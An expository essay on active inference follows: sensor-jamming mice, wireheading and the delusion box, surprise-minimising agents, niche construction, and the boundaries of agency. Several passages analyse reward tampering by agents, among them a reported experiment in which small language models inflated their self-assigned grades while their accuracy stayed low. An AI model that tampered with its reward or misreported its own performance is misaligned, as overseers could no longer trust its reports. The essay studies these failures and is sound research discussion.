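G(π) = D[ q(h | π) ‖ p(h | m) ] + Σ q(h | π) × H[ p(s | h, π) ]

The second term now depends on the policy π because jamming changes how the sensor responds. If the mouse's preferences give the warm place a probability of 90%, staying in the cold has a risk of −ln 0.1, or about 2.303, whatever the sensor reads.

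| What the mouse does | Score if it prefers sensations | Score if it prefers places |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the cold, sensor working | 1.210 | 2.628 |
| Stays in the cold, sensor jammed | 0.315 | 2.303 |
| Goes to the warm place, sensor working | 0.514 | 0.606 |
| Goes to the warm place, sensor jammed | 0.315 | 0.105 |

A mouse that cares about places will go to the warm one, which is a large improvement, but it still does best by jamming its sensor when it gets there. A stuck sensor has no noise, so the formula scores it as perfectly unambiguous even though its readings contain no information.

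Some recent models do steer agents by hidden states. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) adds a prior over policies that directs the agent towards preferred states rather than preferred outcomes. Torresan and his co-authors compared four ways of setting preferences over states for agents navigating a simple grid. Agents with intermediate goals performed best overall, though they learned less about how their actions changed the environment. These agents observed their state directly, so they had no way to make their observations differ from their actual state.

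### What information is worth

A mouse that jams its sensor in a warm nest may not notice if the nest gets cold. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a draught will chill the nest in the second hour. With a jammed sensor, the mouse scores 0.105 for the first hour and 0.511 for the second, a total of 0.616. Assume, generously, that a mouse with a working sensor would always notice the draught in time and move somewhere warm. It would score 0.606 for each hour, a total of 1.21. Lower scores are better, so even a mouse that prefers warm places should accept an even chance of being cold to get rid of the noise in its sensor.

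This result depends on the sensor's noise. If we count only risk, the mouse with the working sensor scores 0.211 over the two hours, and the mouse with the jammed sensor still scores 0.616. So information is useful in this example, because it helps the mouse make better choices later. But the ambiguity term adds 0.500 nats an hour to the score for a noisy sensor and nothing for a jammed one.

Expected free energy rewards curiosity when preferences are about sensations, which gives the mouse a more direct reason to keep its sensor working. If the mouse has no idea which place it is in, one reading from its working sensor provides 0.275 nats of information on average. This lowers the score for looking to 0.586, which is still worse than the 0.315 for jamming. With a perfect sensor, looking would score 0.119 and be the better choice. But once the mouse knew it was in the warm place, it would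 have nothing more to learn, and looking and jamming would both score 0.315.

Torresan and colleagues also reward novelty, the amount the agent expects to learn about how states produce observations and how actions change states. This could lead a curious mouse to jam its sensor at least once to find out what happens. Results in practice are also mixed. *Deconstructing deep active inference* reports simulations in which the epistemic term used in neural-network agents lost information instead of gaining it, and describes the right formula for that term as an open question.

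### An agent that doesn't know its sensor is stuck

Preferring warm places helps only if the mouse's model accounts for the jammed sensor. Suppose the mouse is in the cold place, 10% confident that it is in the warm one, when its sensor sticks on "comfortable" without its knowledge. If it treats each reading as genuine, one reading raises its confidence to 47%, two raise it to 88% and three raise it to 98%. The mouse then believes it is in the place it prefers and has no reason to move.

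*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends that artificial agents calculate utility from their model of the environment instead of from their raw observations. It concedes that the model must be accurate, since an agent that modelled a pistol as a hair dryer might shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. The article considers this a much simpler failure than wireheading, but the mouse with the stuck sensor shows how one can lead to the other.

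The mouse could protect itself by considering that its sensor might be stuck on "comfortable". A working sensor in a warm place reads "comfortable" only 80% of the time, while a stuck one always does. Each comfortable reading therefore multiplies the odds of a stuck sensor, relative to a working one in a warm place, by 1.25. If the mouse started with odds of a thousand to one against a stuck sensor, 31 comfortable readings in a row would make the odds about even. The mouse can thus use model evidence to detect tampering, because genuine data from a noisy sensor should contain some errors. But a mouse that preferred comfortable sensations would have good reason to leave the sensor stuck even after discovering the fault.

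*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposed a different remedy. The agent treats the reward signal as evidence about a utility function that it has to learn, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to get as much reward as possible. A constraint on the agent's actions removes the incentive to tamper with the signal. An accurate signal is then useful to the agent even when it indicates low reward.

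### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Ring and Orseau placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the environment, which alters each observation according to a program that the agent chooses.

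A reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will do so, at the latest, once its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. This threshold is 67% for an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5, and 91% for one that expects 0.9.

An agent whose goal is defined by its observations gets more utility for reaching the goal sooner, so it uses the box whenever faking those observations takes fewer steps than achieving the goal. An agent that gets utility for each correct prediction uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. Of the four learning agents, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It gets utility from observations that rule out possible environments, and the output of its own program gives it no information about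 the world beyond the box.

The agent that collects correct predictions is closest to the simple version of self-evidencing, in which an agent only tries to make its input unsurprising. It has no preferences about what it predicts, so it resembles the agent in the dark room, except that it has also found a way to make its input even more predictable. The goal-seeking agent is more like the mouse that prefers comfortable sensations.

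Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by allowing the environment to change their code. They also introduced an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. They think it would generally ignore the box, because the box gives it no information about threats to its code. It would use the box only in environments that punished it for not doing so. The agent that collects correct predictions faces what they call a "cruel dilemma", because it has to learn about dangers in its environment to live longer, but learning means making prediction errors. They suspect it would find the box quite appealing. A reinforcement-learning agent can avoid the dilemma by changing only the reward and leaving the rest of its observations alone.

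These arguments concern idealised agents, and some cover only special cases. The outcome also depends heavily on what each agent wants. The survival agent's preference is about something the box can't alter, just as the mouse that prefers warm places can't get to a warmer one by jamming its sensor. Ring and Orseau's results are therefore a problem for a self-evidencing agent only if its preferences concern input alone.

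### Training agents to avoid surprise

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) tested whether avoiding surprise could produce useful behaviour in a working software agent. The agent begins each episode of a game or simulation with an empty record of the states it has seen. After every action, it gets a reward equal to the log probability of the new state under a model fitted to that record. It then adds the new state to the record and updates the model. It has no fixed preferences, so it seeks out whatever has become familiar.

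After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played Tetris almost perfectly, without losing a game. It did as well as an agent that Berseth and colleagues trained on the game's own penalty for losing. A full board is unusual, so clearing rows keeps the board familiar. Agents that sought novelty built ever more varied piles of blocks and played worse over time. In two shooting games, the surprise-avoiding agent learned to avoid damage from enemy fireballs. A simulated humanoid braced itself at the edge of a cliff, and another hopped forward to stay on a treadmill moving at one metre per second.

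Berseth and colleagues attribute this to unstable environments, in which surprising things happen unless the agent prevents them. They found that in Tetris, compared with acting at random, avoiding surprise lowered the entropy of the states visited by 11.9 on their scale, while seeking novelty raised it by 1.5. They expect that in an environment where little happens by itself, the agent would find trivial ways of avoiding surprise.

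None of these tasks gave the agent a way to change its own sensors. It could make its observations more predictable only by controlling the blocks, the enemies or its balance, so the results don't show that it would avoid tampering with its sensors if that were easier. Berseth and colleagues point out that the agent's behaviour depends strongly on which kinds of observation it receives, and suggest that designers could use this to specify tasks. An agent that could choose its own observations could reduce its surprise by dropping the ones that varied most.

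A maze task shows that an agent can sometimes reduce surprise overall by accepting more of it at first. Enemies pursue the agent, which can escape into a room they can't enter, but the doors to that room change position in every episode. Looking for the doors makes the early part of the episode more surprising but the rest much less so. With only the goal of avoiding surprise, the agent didn't explore enough to reach the room. It succeeded when Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for exploring.

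Later work often combined the two drives. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021), two policies take turns controlling the same agent, one trying to increase surprise and the other to reduce it. The policy that reduces surprise learned to lock the agent in a dark room, so some trained agents do reach the solution that philosophers use as an example. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that chooses to increase or reduce surprise, depending on which has the larger effect on entropy. It settled on reducing surprise in Tetris. But in games such as Seaquest and Space Invaders, controlling entropy was only weakly related to the score.

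Researchers have also used surprise minimization to supplement an ordinary goal. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) adds it to a reward for setting energy prices, with a weight of about 0.12, and reports steadier energy use. With a weight that small, an agent would gain less by sacrificing the main goal to avoid surprise.

*Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors* (2025) brings a similar idea into active inference. It proposes that an agent with no external reward can get goals from a "self-prior", a learned model of its own sensory experiences. An infant reaching for something it feels or sees is an example. This is a plausible way for preferences to develop, but an agent that learns its preferences from what it usually senses may come to prefer the reading of a sensor that has been stuck for long enough.

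### Other senses, longer plans and death

An animal has many senses, and a mouse that jammed the temperature sensor in its skin would still feel itself shiver. With the numbers used above, a comfortable reading multiplies the odds of being warm by 8, and a chilly reading from an independent sensor of the same kind divides them by 4.5. Two working sensors that read chilly would therefore outweigh one jammed at comfortable. A deep model of the body, which links temperature to heart rate, hunger and movement, makes a false reading harder to maintain. But an agent that can reduce the precision of its own signals to move could also discount the working sensors.

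*The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (Buteau, 2026) argues that expected free energy itself discourages tampering. An agent that considers changing its perception always incurs an ambiguity penalty, because it can't easily predict how it would perceive things after the change. This is reasonable for a complicated change, such as replacing its eyes with unfamiliar ones, but wrong for the jammed sensor. A jammed sensor's readings are easier to predict than a working one's, so jamming removes the ambiguity penalty altogether.

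Planning further ahead doesn't always help either. Africa and Ting prove that if tampering is always available and always gives the maximum reward, it beats every honest action that gives less, however much the agent cares about the future. If the best honest action earns at most 0.8 out of 1, tampering is better by at least 0.2.

They also trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do short tasks and grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward for summarizing news articles rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external grader, its accuracy was about 0.20. Some of the inflation came from ordinary overconfidence, since self-grades for summaries were about 0.55 too high even when they didn't affect the reward, compared with 0.92 too high when they determined it. The models were not active inference agents, and inflating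 a grade is a very simple kind of tampering. But the experiment shows that training can lead a system to tamper without anyone designing it to.

The assumption that tampering will always be available fails if the mouse can die. Suppose the mouse's preferences give being dead a probability of one in ten thousand. Each hour that it expects to be dead then adds a penalty of 9.21 nats. In the original example, a mouse that preferred comfortable sensations reduced its penalty by about 0.2 nats an hour by jamming its sensor in the cold. One expected hour of death would cancel out about 46 hours of that reduction. But a mouse that planned only one day ahead would still jam the sensor, even if it expected the cold to kill it on the third day.

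The score also has to include the penalty. Surprisal is never negative when there are only a few possible readings, so an agent that only tried to keep its total surprisal over its lifetime low could do well by dying early and sensing nothing more. To avoid this, we have to count being dead as a very bad state, which again means giving the agent preferences about something other than its sensations.

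Natural selection can penalize tampering even if the animal doesn't. *Deep Active Inference* (2017) observes that agents whose sense organs were poor guides to the relevant physical states "would not last very long". This helps explain why mice can't switch off their temperature receptors, but not what an animal would do if it encountered a kind of tampering its ancestors never faced. A LessWrong post, *irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking*, considers what would stop a machine that wants to observe paperclips from connecting its sensors to a simulator of endless paperclips. One answer it discusses is that agents have suitable priors about their internal states. It also suggests that being inconsistent about its goals might protect an agent. Evolution could have given the mouse such priors, but a newly built machine would need to get them from its designers or its training.

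### Painkillers and agreeable news

People do tamper with their senses, often sensibly. Someone who takes a painkiller after an operation already knows why it hurts and would learn little more from the pain. They are like the mouse that jams its sensor in a warm place. A runner who numbs a broken ankle to finish a race is more like the mouse in the cold, because the injury gets worse while the signal improves. The two cases differ in the state of the body, so a theory based only on how well sensations match preferences cannot distinguish them.

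Ring and Orseau compare their reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, but point out that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world. They think the agents that replace all their observations, and so blind themselves, are closer to human drug users.

Selective exposure, the habit of seeking out information that agrees with one's views, changes what reaches the senses without altering the senses themselves. Hohwy allows for something like this when he writes that what we see is "filtered through what we want and believe". Someone who buys only newspapers that support their party will read accurate reports of its successes and nothing about its failures. If they treat three favourable articles as independent evidence, they make the same mistake as the mouse that took three readings from a stuck sensor. But they can enjoy the articles without becoming much more confident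 in their views if they remember why they chose the newspaper.

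## Changing the environment until it fits the model

A mouse that lines its nest with dry grass gets the same comfortable signals as a mouse that jams its temperature receptors. But the grass warms the nest, so the signals are accurate. Biologists use the term niche construction when organisms modify their own or others' surroundings. Earthworms burrow and change soil chemistry, beavers dam streams, and termites build mounds.

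These changes can outlast the animals that made them. *Extended active inference* (Constant, Clark and colleagues, 2020) discusses the common earthworm, which has roughly the same kidneys as its freshwater ancestors. These kidneys get rid of excess water, which is useful in a pond but ought to be a handicap on land. A plausible explanation is that earthworms keep the soil around them moist, so natural selection put less pressure on them to evolve kidneys that save water. Biologists call this selective niche construction, because it changes the selection pressures on later generations. In developmental niche construction, the altered surroundings change how individuals grow and what they learn.

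An organism can lower its surprisal by making its surroundings more predictable. Suppose a mouse feels a chill 27% of the time, as its model predicts, so its average surprisal is 0.583 nats. It then plugs the gaps in its nest and feels a chill only 5% of the time. Its average surprisal falls to 0.364 nats under the old model, and to 0.199 once the mouse learns how rare chills have become. Pups that grow up in the nest can learn the new model from the start, but a chill will surprise them more, with a surprisal of 3.00 nats instead of 1.31.

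### A path through the grass

People who cut across a park flatten the grass, and the faint trail attracts others, who wear it deeper. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* simulates how such a "desire path" could form. The agent starts in one corner of a grid of 64 squares and prefers to reach another corner without stepping on "closed" squares. It sees only the square it is on, plans one move ahead, and makes 16 moves in each trial.

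The agent learns by keeping two counts for each square, one for the times the square looked open and one for the times it looked closed. The starting counts determine how quickly its beliefs change. If both start at 1/8, one closed observation raises the probability that the square is closed from 50% to 90%. If both start at 2, the same observation raises it only to 60%.

The environment also has counts, which set the actual probability that a square looks open. Each time the agent visits a square, the simulation adds one to that square's open count, whatever the agent saw there. Suppose a closed square starts with a closed count of 1 and an open count near zero. After one visit, it will look open about half the time. If the closed count were 16, it would take 16 visits to reach the same probability.

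Bruineberg and his co-authors varied the starting counts of both the agent and the environment. After four trials, the four combinations had led to different behaviour:

| | Environment changes quickly | Environment changes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Agent learns quickly | Opens a shortcut but doesn't use it | Learns the existing open route |
| Agent learns slowly | Wears a shortcut and uses it | Learns no open route |

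Every agent first heads straight for its goal. The quick learner finds closed squares in the way and never goes back to them, so it doesn't discover that its visit has begun to open them. The slow learner needs more evidence, so it keeps taking the direct route until the squares have opened.

The quick learner in the slowly changing environment learned the route that was already there, and over 32 trials it had the lowest free energy, lower than that of the agent that wore its own path. In the quickly changing environment, the quick learner kept altering the squares it was trying to predict. Changing the environment did help the slow learner, whose free energy gradually fell as the shortcut formed. Whether an agent gains by changing its surroundings therefore depends on how fast it can learn about the changes.

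The agent's model also didn't include the effect of its steps on the grid. Bruineberg and his co-authors left this out because they wanted a path to emerge without planning. The simulation shows how an agent can improve its surroundings by accident while pursuing a goal. It doesn't show an agent that builds something because it expects the result to lower its surprisal, as a mouse might when it plugs a draught.

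### Whether the environment learns

The agent's counts and the environment's counts follow almost the same rule, and Bruineberg and his co-authors describe both as learning. In *A variational approach to niche construction*, Constant, Ramstead and colleagues (2018) generalize the comparison. A Markov blanket has two sides, so we can swap the labels and treat the animal's actions as the environment's sensations. They conclude that the agent and its niche must be "inferring each other".

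In *Extended active inference*, Constant and colleagues write down a free energy for the niche:

F = D[ q(i) ‖ p(i | a) ] − ln p(a)

Here, *a* is the organism's action and *i* is the internal state behind it, such as a walker's desire to reach a café. The surroundings encode *q(i)*, a "belief" about that state. The last term is the surprisal of the action. If a well-worn path crosses the park, someone walking along it is unsurprising, and the path gives other walkers a clue about where the café is.

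The main illustration in the 2018 paper is a simulation of two songbirds with the same kind of generative model. Their songs diverge when the birds can't hear each other and synchronize when they can. Constant and colleagues argue that this synchrony minimizes the free energy of both birds. If one bird has less precise beliefs about the song, it learns from the other. But each bird's environment is another bird with its own model, so the simulation shows that two learners can come to agree. It doesn't show whether a path or a burrow learns anything.

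The general argument also has gaps. The proof that synchrony minimizes both free energies is only heuristic, and for simplicity it covers the case where the two sides mirror each other exactly. It also assumes that the niche, like the organism, is ergodic, but a niche that animals keep rebuilding for generations may never settle into fixed statistics.

By the formula, a path can be wrong about what walkers want. If the café closes, the path will go on indicating a desire that walkers no longer have, until the grass grows back. But the park does nothing with this information, whereas a mouse uses its estimate of where it is to decide where to go. A tree ring also carries information about an old drought, and we don't need to say that the tree believes there was one. Bruineberg and his co-authors make a similar concession about their grid, which they call "merely reactive". It forms no expectations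 about the agent and doesn't lure the agent into particular behaviour.

By 2020 Constant and colleagues were more cautious. They say that the symmetry between brain and niche is a modelling "analogue" that lets researchers write equations and run simulations, and they deny that we must understand the two in the same way. This is a good reply to the charge of confusing a path with a mind, but it means giving up the claim that a niche must be inferring anything. "The environment expects the agent" is then literally true only where the environment contains other agents, as it does for the birds.

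### What later generations inherit

The idea of inherited niches doesn't depend on whether burrows have beliefs. Constant and colleagues give the example of bearded capuchin monkeys in Brazil, which crack palm nuts by placing them on a stone or wooden anvil and hitting them with a stone. Young monkeys watch the adults, but watching isn't enough to learn the skill. The adults also leave behind hammer stones, broken shells and oily residue, which can mark a site for years and draw the young back to practise.

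These traces reduce a young monkey's uncertainty about where to go and which stones to use, so it can get by with a simpler model. In the 2020 paper, Constant and colleagues call it "uploading" when a whole task moves into the shared surroundings and later generations can rely on it. One of their examples is spicing food. Some spices kill dangerous microbes in meat, and people who follow their grandparents' recipes get the benefit without knowing why.

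Inheritance also has drawbacks. An animal that relies on its surroundings for part of a task may lose the ability to do that task without them, or never acquire it. The earthworm's kidneys, for example, suit it only while it has moist soil.

### Shelters and jammed sensors

Building a shelter, like turning down the tap on a hot shower, changes the hidden state as well as the observation, whereas jamming a sensor changes only the observation.

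Expected free energy reflects this difference only if the mouse's preferences do. If insulation would turn the cold place into a warm one, building scores the same as walking to a warm place. Leaving aside effort, a mouse that prefers warm places should therefore build instead of jamming its sensor in the cold, while a mouse that prefers comfortable sensations will still jam the sensor.

A heated house is a shelter in this sense, because the rooms really are warm. But the heating doesn't change the weather, so someone who feels the warmth accurately can still be wrong to infer that it is mild outside. Whether a change counts as a shelter or a corrupted signal therefore depends on which hidden state the person is trying to learn about.

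This matters more for an echo chamber, where people hear mostly their own opinions from one another. Suppose someone who supports a new tax surrounds herself with friends who support it. She correctly expects them to agree with her, because she has changed her social environment to fit that expectation. But if she treats their agreement as evidence that the tax will work, she has done something closer to jamming a sensor, because they would agree with her whether it worked or not.

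Readers of one-sided newspapers can make the same mistake, and its effect can be large. Suppose someone is undecided about whether a tax works, and thinks a friend is 70% likely to praise it if it does and 30% likely if it doesn't. Praise from three friends would then raise that person's confidence to about 93%, when it should have stayed at 50%.

The members of such a group are also one another's environment. Bruineberg and his co-authors suggest that a stubborn agent could force more flexible ones to adapt to it. In the birdsong simulation too, the bird with less precise beliefs was the one that learned. Precision here means confidence, so a group could converge on its most confident member's opinion even if that opinion was wrong.

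A habitat can also be predictable and harmful without deceiving anyone. Suppose a family cooks over an open fire in a hut with no chimney, and the children grow up expecting smoke. The smoke damages their lungs, but it doesn't surprise them, and comparing their sensations with the true state of the hut reveals no error. To say what is wrong with the hut, we need to know what smoke does to lungs, just as we needed physiology to say what was wrong with a diabetic mouse's usual blood sugar.

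The free-energy accounts contain little about such cases. Constant and colleagues speculate that a niche may become maladaptive if its cues grow too salient, because organism and environment both need to stay open to change. They admit that they have so far covered only positive feedback. *Extended active inference* explicitly excludes harmful products such as faeces from the niche it models.

### What this adds to natural selection

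Many evolutionary biologists accept that organisms change their surroundings, which is called niche construction, but doubt that this is an evolutionary process in its own right. Natural selection systematically keeps traits that help organisms reproduce. Niche construction doesn't seem to favour reproduction in this way, since the environments that organisms create can raise or lower their reproductive success. According to Constant and colleagues, Richard Dawkins also objects that most effects of organisms on their surroundings are too loosely tied to the organisms' genes to count. A beaver's dam can help its descendants and so favour the genes for building dams, but the dam's effects on other species are by-products.

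Constant and colleagues reply that niche construction does have a direction, on average and over time. Organisms change their surroundings in line with their prior expectations, and natural selection has retained the expectations that suit them. This explains why beavers don't build dams at random. But the explanation relies on natural selection to account for why the expectations suit the organisms, and a biologist could give the same explanation in terms of genes and behaviour without mentioning free energy.

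Fabry (2021) argues in *Limiting the explanatory scope of extended active inference* that the account can help explain how an organism and its niche coordinate, but doesn't capture the causes at work in selective or developmental niche construction. The path simulation fits her claim about selection, since its single agent has fixed preferences and never reproduces, so nothing in it could evolve. Her claim about development is harder to assess from the simulation, because the agent learns from a grid it has changed.

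One could answer the complaint that the theory has no place for selection by bringing evolution into the same mathematics. In *A Variational Synthesis of Evolutionary and Developmental Dynamics*, Friston, Friedman and colleagues formulate natural selection so that slow changes in a lineage and faster changes in individual organisms constrain each other. This formulation would still need to predict something that ordinary evolutionary theory doesn't.

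Researchers could try such a test with the capuchins by clearing the stones and shells from some nut-cracking sites and seeing whether young monkeys there take longer to learn. A delay would show that the inherited niche matters, but anyone who thinks monkeys learn from what adults leave behind would predict it. To support the free-energy account in particular, researchers would have to calculate beforehand how much uncertainty the stones and shells remove, and use this to predict the length of the delay better than a simpler theory of learning could.

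## Which things self-evidence, and to what degree

A pebble keeps its shape and composition for far longer than a mouse lives. If a thing gathers evidence for a model by staying in its usual states, the pebble seems to do this better than the mouse. Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, accept that anything that exists "must, in some sense, be self-evidencing". The obvious objection is that we learn nothing about agents from a notion that also covers pebbles, flames and pendulums.

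Hohwy excludes pebbles by limiting his discussion to self-organising, active systems, but the mathematics doesn't require this limit. *Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021) treats the molecules on a pebble's surface as sensory states, the molecules next to them as active states and the rest as internal states. The pebble acts on its surroundings in the formal sense, since it gives off heat and changes how water flows around it.

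One reply is that living things constantly exchange matter and energy with their surroundings to stay away from equilibrium, and a pebble doesn't need to. That excludes the pebble, but as van Es and Kirchhoff point out, some nonliving systems also maintain a steady state away from equilibrium. A candle flame does so for as long as the wax lasts.

### The Markov blanket trick

In *The Markov Blanket Trick*, Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) argue that the free energy principle is just a way of extending Bayesian inference to every domain. Once we have found a system's Markov blanket, we can treat the blanket's states as data and the states inside it as estimates of what lies outside. We can then describe the system, whether a brain or a pebble, as inferring the causes of its input.

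A published comment, *One person's modus ponens* (2022), accepts this account of the method but disputes the premise that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket, which would put them outside the principle's scope. If the comment is right, the principle is as general as its defenders say. But the problem of the pebble then gets worse, because the principle covers more systems without distinguishing them from agents.

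Raja and colleagues also argue that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. A steam engine's governor illustrates what this could mean.

### A governor that performs active inference

A Watt governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle, from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens again. In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of intelligent-looking control without internal representations.

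Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, redescribed it as an agent that minimizes free energy. They began by writing a generative model from the governor's point of view:

ψ = x + noise

rate of change of x = −α(x − ψ₀) + noise

Here ψ is the angle of the arms, which the governor "observes", and x is the hidden state of the engine that produces this angle. The angle at which the arms settle for a given load is ψ₀, and α measures how quickly the model expects the engine to return to it. If the noise follows bell curves and the engine is near equilibrium, then apart from constant terms, free energy is

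F = (ψ − μ)² / 2v + α²(μ − ψ₀)² / 2u

Here μ is the governor's estimate of x, and v and u are the variances of the two kinds of noise. The formula has the same form as the one for a mouse estimating its skin temperature. Lowering F by changing μ counts as perception, and lowering it by moving the valve, which in turn moves the arms, counts as action.

Suppose the arms should settle at 30 degrees, but the engine speeds up and they rise to 35. Let both variances be 1. If α is 0.1, the best estimate is 34.95 degrees, which is so close to the measured angle that the governor has almost no error left to correct by acting. If α is 10, the best estimate is 30.05 degrees, and an error of nearly 5 degrees remains. Baltieri and colleagues assumed that α is very large. The estimate then stays at the target angle ψ₀ whatever the arms do, and the governor acts in proportion to the gap between the measured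 angle ψ and ψ₀.

They also set the precision of the arm signal to k/I, where k is a constant that relates the height of the balls to the engine's torque, and I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, or its resistance to changes in speed. With a convenient choice for how strongly action affects the angle, they recovered the standard equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium.

The derivation works, but the psychological terms explain very little. Doubling the flywheel's inertia halves the "precision" of the governor's senses, even though the arms track the spindle exactly as before. Perception also has no role, because the estimate never changes. Baltieri and colleagues chose the model's parameters to reproduce a device that had regulated engines long before the model existed, and Raja and colleagues object to this kind of modelling.

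Baltieri and colleagues say that we could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They think the generative model belongs to the observer, and that looking for it inside the governor would be a category mistake, since even an electron obeys Coulomb's law without calculating its distance from other electrons. If they are right, a governor that runs steadily provides evidence for an engineer's model of the governor but doesn't gather evidence for a model of its own. In the same way, a thermometer reading can give a biologist evidence that a mouse is alive.

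*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes being a model from having one. To an outside observer, the governor is a model of its environment, whereas a brain has a generative model if it uses one to reduce prediction error. We are justified in saying that a system has a model if doing so leads to new, testable predictions. The distinction is useful, and it means that having a Markov blanket isn't enough to make something an agent.

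### Pendulums and riverbanks

Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) share the worry that the blanket formulation is too broad, and their paper *The Markov blankets of life* is the main attempt within the theory to separate organisms from pendulums. They start with Huygens's pendulum clocks, which hang from the same beam and synchronize because each pendulum moves the beam slightly, and the beam moves the other pendulum. They treat the beam as a Markov blanket between the two pendulums. If someone held the beam still, the clocks would not synchronize.

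Once the pendulums have synchronized, we can infer one's state from the other's. Suppose each is on the left half the time, and they are on opposite sides 95% of the time. Seeing which side one is on then reduces our uncertainty about the other's side by about 0.49 nats, out of a possible 0.69. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that because of this shared information, we can describe each pendulum as inferring the other. They call this "mere active inference", and acknowledge using "sensory" and "active" very broadly, for the pendulum's velocity and position.

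But shared information isn't enough for inference. Two accurate clocks in different houses would share just as much if someone had set them going together, even though neither would affect the other.

In adaptive active inference, a system chooses actions by their expected consequences, so it can change how it is coupled to its surroundings. Kirchhoff and colleagues imagine pendulums that could jump from beam to beam. Such a pendulum would need a model that included other pendulums, and it would look for a beam whose movements revealed another.

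Such a model has temporal depth, which means that it assigns future states probabilities that depend on what the system does. Suppose a mouse must choose between a nest by a river and a nest uphill. For the next hour, each has a one in a thousand chance of flooding. In the second hour, the chance rises to 20% by the river and stays the same uphill. The mouse's preferences assign being flooded a probability of one in a thousand, and the mouse can always tell whether its nest is dry. If its model covers only the next hour, both nests have an expected free energy of zero, so the mouse has no reason to prefer either. If its model covers two hours, the uphill nest still scores zero but the riverside nest scores 0.88, so the mouse goes uphill while both nests are still dry.

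Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that an organism needs a model with temporal depth to survive. An animal that can't swim may fall into a river or keep away from it, so they say it must have beliefs about where its movements will lead. But an inherited reflex to back away from running water would also keep it out of the river. They themselves use natural selection to explain how the animal comes to avoid rivers. An animal with no beliefs about water might go in out of curiosity and drown, and after some generations its surviving relatives would expect creatures like themselves not to be in water. Selection could just as easily have produced the reflex, so an animal's survival isn't evidence that its model has temporal depth.

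They also say that the pendulum, unlike an organism, is "enslaved" by its here-and-now. But a mouse's memory of a flood is a physical trace in its brain, and so part of its present state. What the mouse does next therefore depends on its present state just as much as the pendulum's next swing does. The difference is that the mouse's present state can represent possible future events.

### A bacterium, a thermostat and other intermediate cases

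Many systems fall between a pendulum and a mouse planning where to nest. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, note that some broad views of cognition include bacteria. They distinguish allostatic agents, which regulate themselves in anticipation of a need, from counterfactual cognisers, which can consider the outcomes of actions they haven't taken. A mouse that warms its body shortly before the cold part of the night is anticipating a need, but a body clock could make it do this without the mouse comparing alternatives.

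An ordinary thermostat is a simple case, because it waits for the room to get cold before it switches on the heating. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a roughly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a new direction. It compares the current concentration of a nutrient with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and tumbles less often if the concentration is rising. This changes its relation to its surroundings, which is part of what Kirchhoff and colleagues mean by "adaptive". But the bacterium can do this by responding to a recent trend, without predicting where each possible direction would take it.

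| System | Corrects deviations | Anticipates needs | Compares possible actions | Type of active inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled pendulum | No | No | No | Mere |
| Ordinary thermostat | Yes | No | No | Mere |
| Bacterium | Yes | Only by following a trend | Probably not | Depends on the definition |
| Planning mouse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adaptive |

The bacterium is hard to classify because the definition of adaptive active inference combines two abilities, adjusting its coupling to the world and choosing between predicted futures. In their essay on sentience, Friston and colleagues expect a spectrum "ranging from protozoa to people", with reflexive systems at one end and systems that hold beliefs about the future at the other, and they call the difference quantitative.

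The path version of the free energy principle suggests another way to classify systems. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and their co-authors call a system a "strange" particle if its actions don't directly influence its own internal states. Such a system can detect its own actions only through its senses, so its internal states can carry information about them as well as about the outside world. We can then describe the system as inferring what it is doing, which makes it appear to have agency.

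A mouse fits this description if we count the states of its muscles as its actions, because its brain learns about them through proprioception. It fits less well if we count the motor commands inside its brain, since these can influence other parts of the brain directly. The bacterium's swimming affects its internal chemistry mainly through its receptors. The pendulum is hard to place because if we call its position active and its velocity sensory, little is left to be an internal state.

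An ordinary thermostat also counts as a strange particle, because its heater affects the switch only by warming the air around the sensor. Inferring one's present actions is a step towards choosing future ones, but the pattern of influences that makes a particle strange can't be enough for planning, because a thermostat has it and doesn't plan.

### Whether the line belongs to the theory

The basic free energy principle doesn't imply that a system compares possible futures. Kirchhoff and colleagues further assume that the only self-consistent prior for an organism is that its actions will minimize expected free energy. Their distinction between systems that compare futures and systems that don't is principled, since the two kinds do differ, but we have to study a system's mechanism to find out which kind it is.

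The distinction also doesn't separate living things from nonliving ones. A bacterium probably doesn't model the consequences of its actions, but an engineer could build a heating controller that does. It would use a weather forecast to predict how the house would respond to several heating schedules, then pick the best one.

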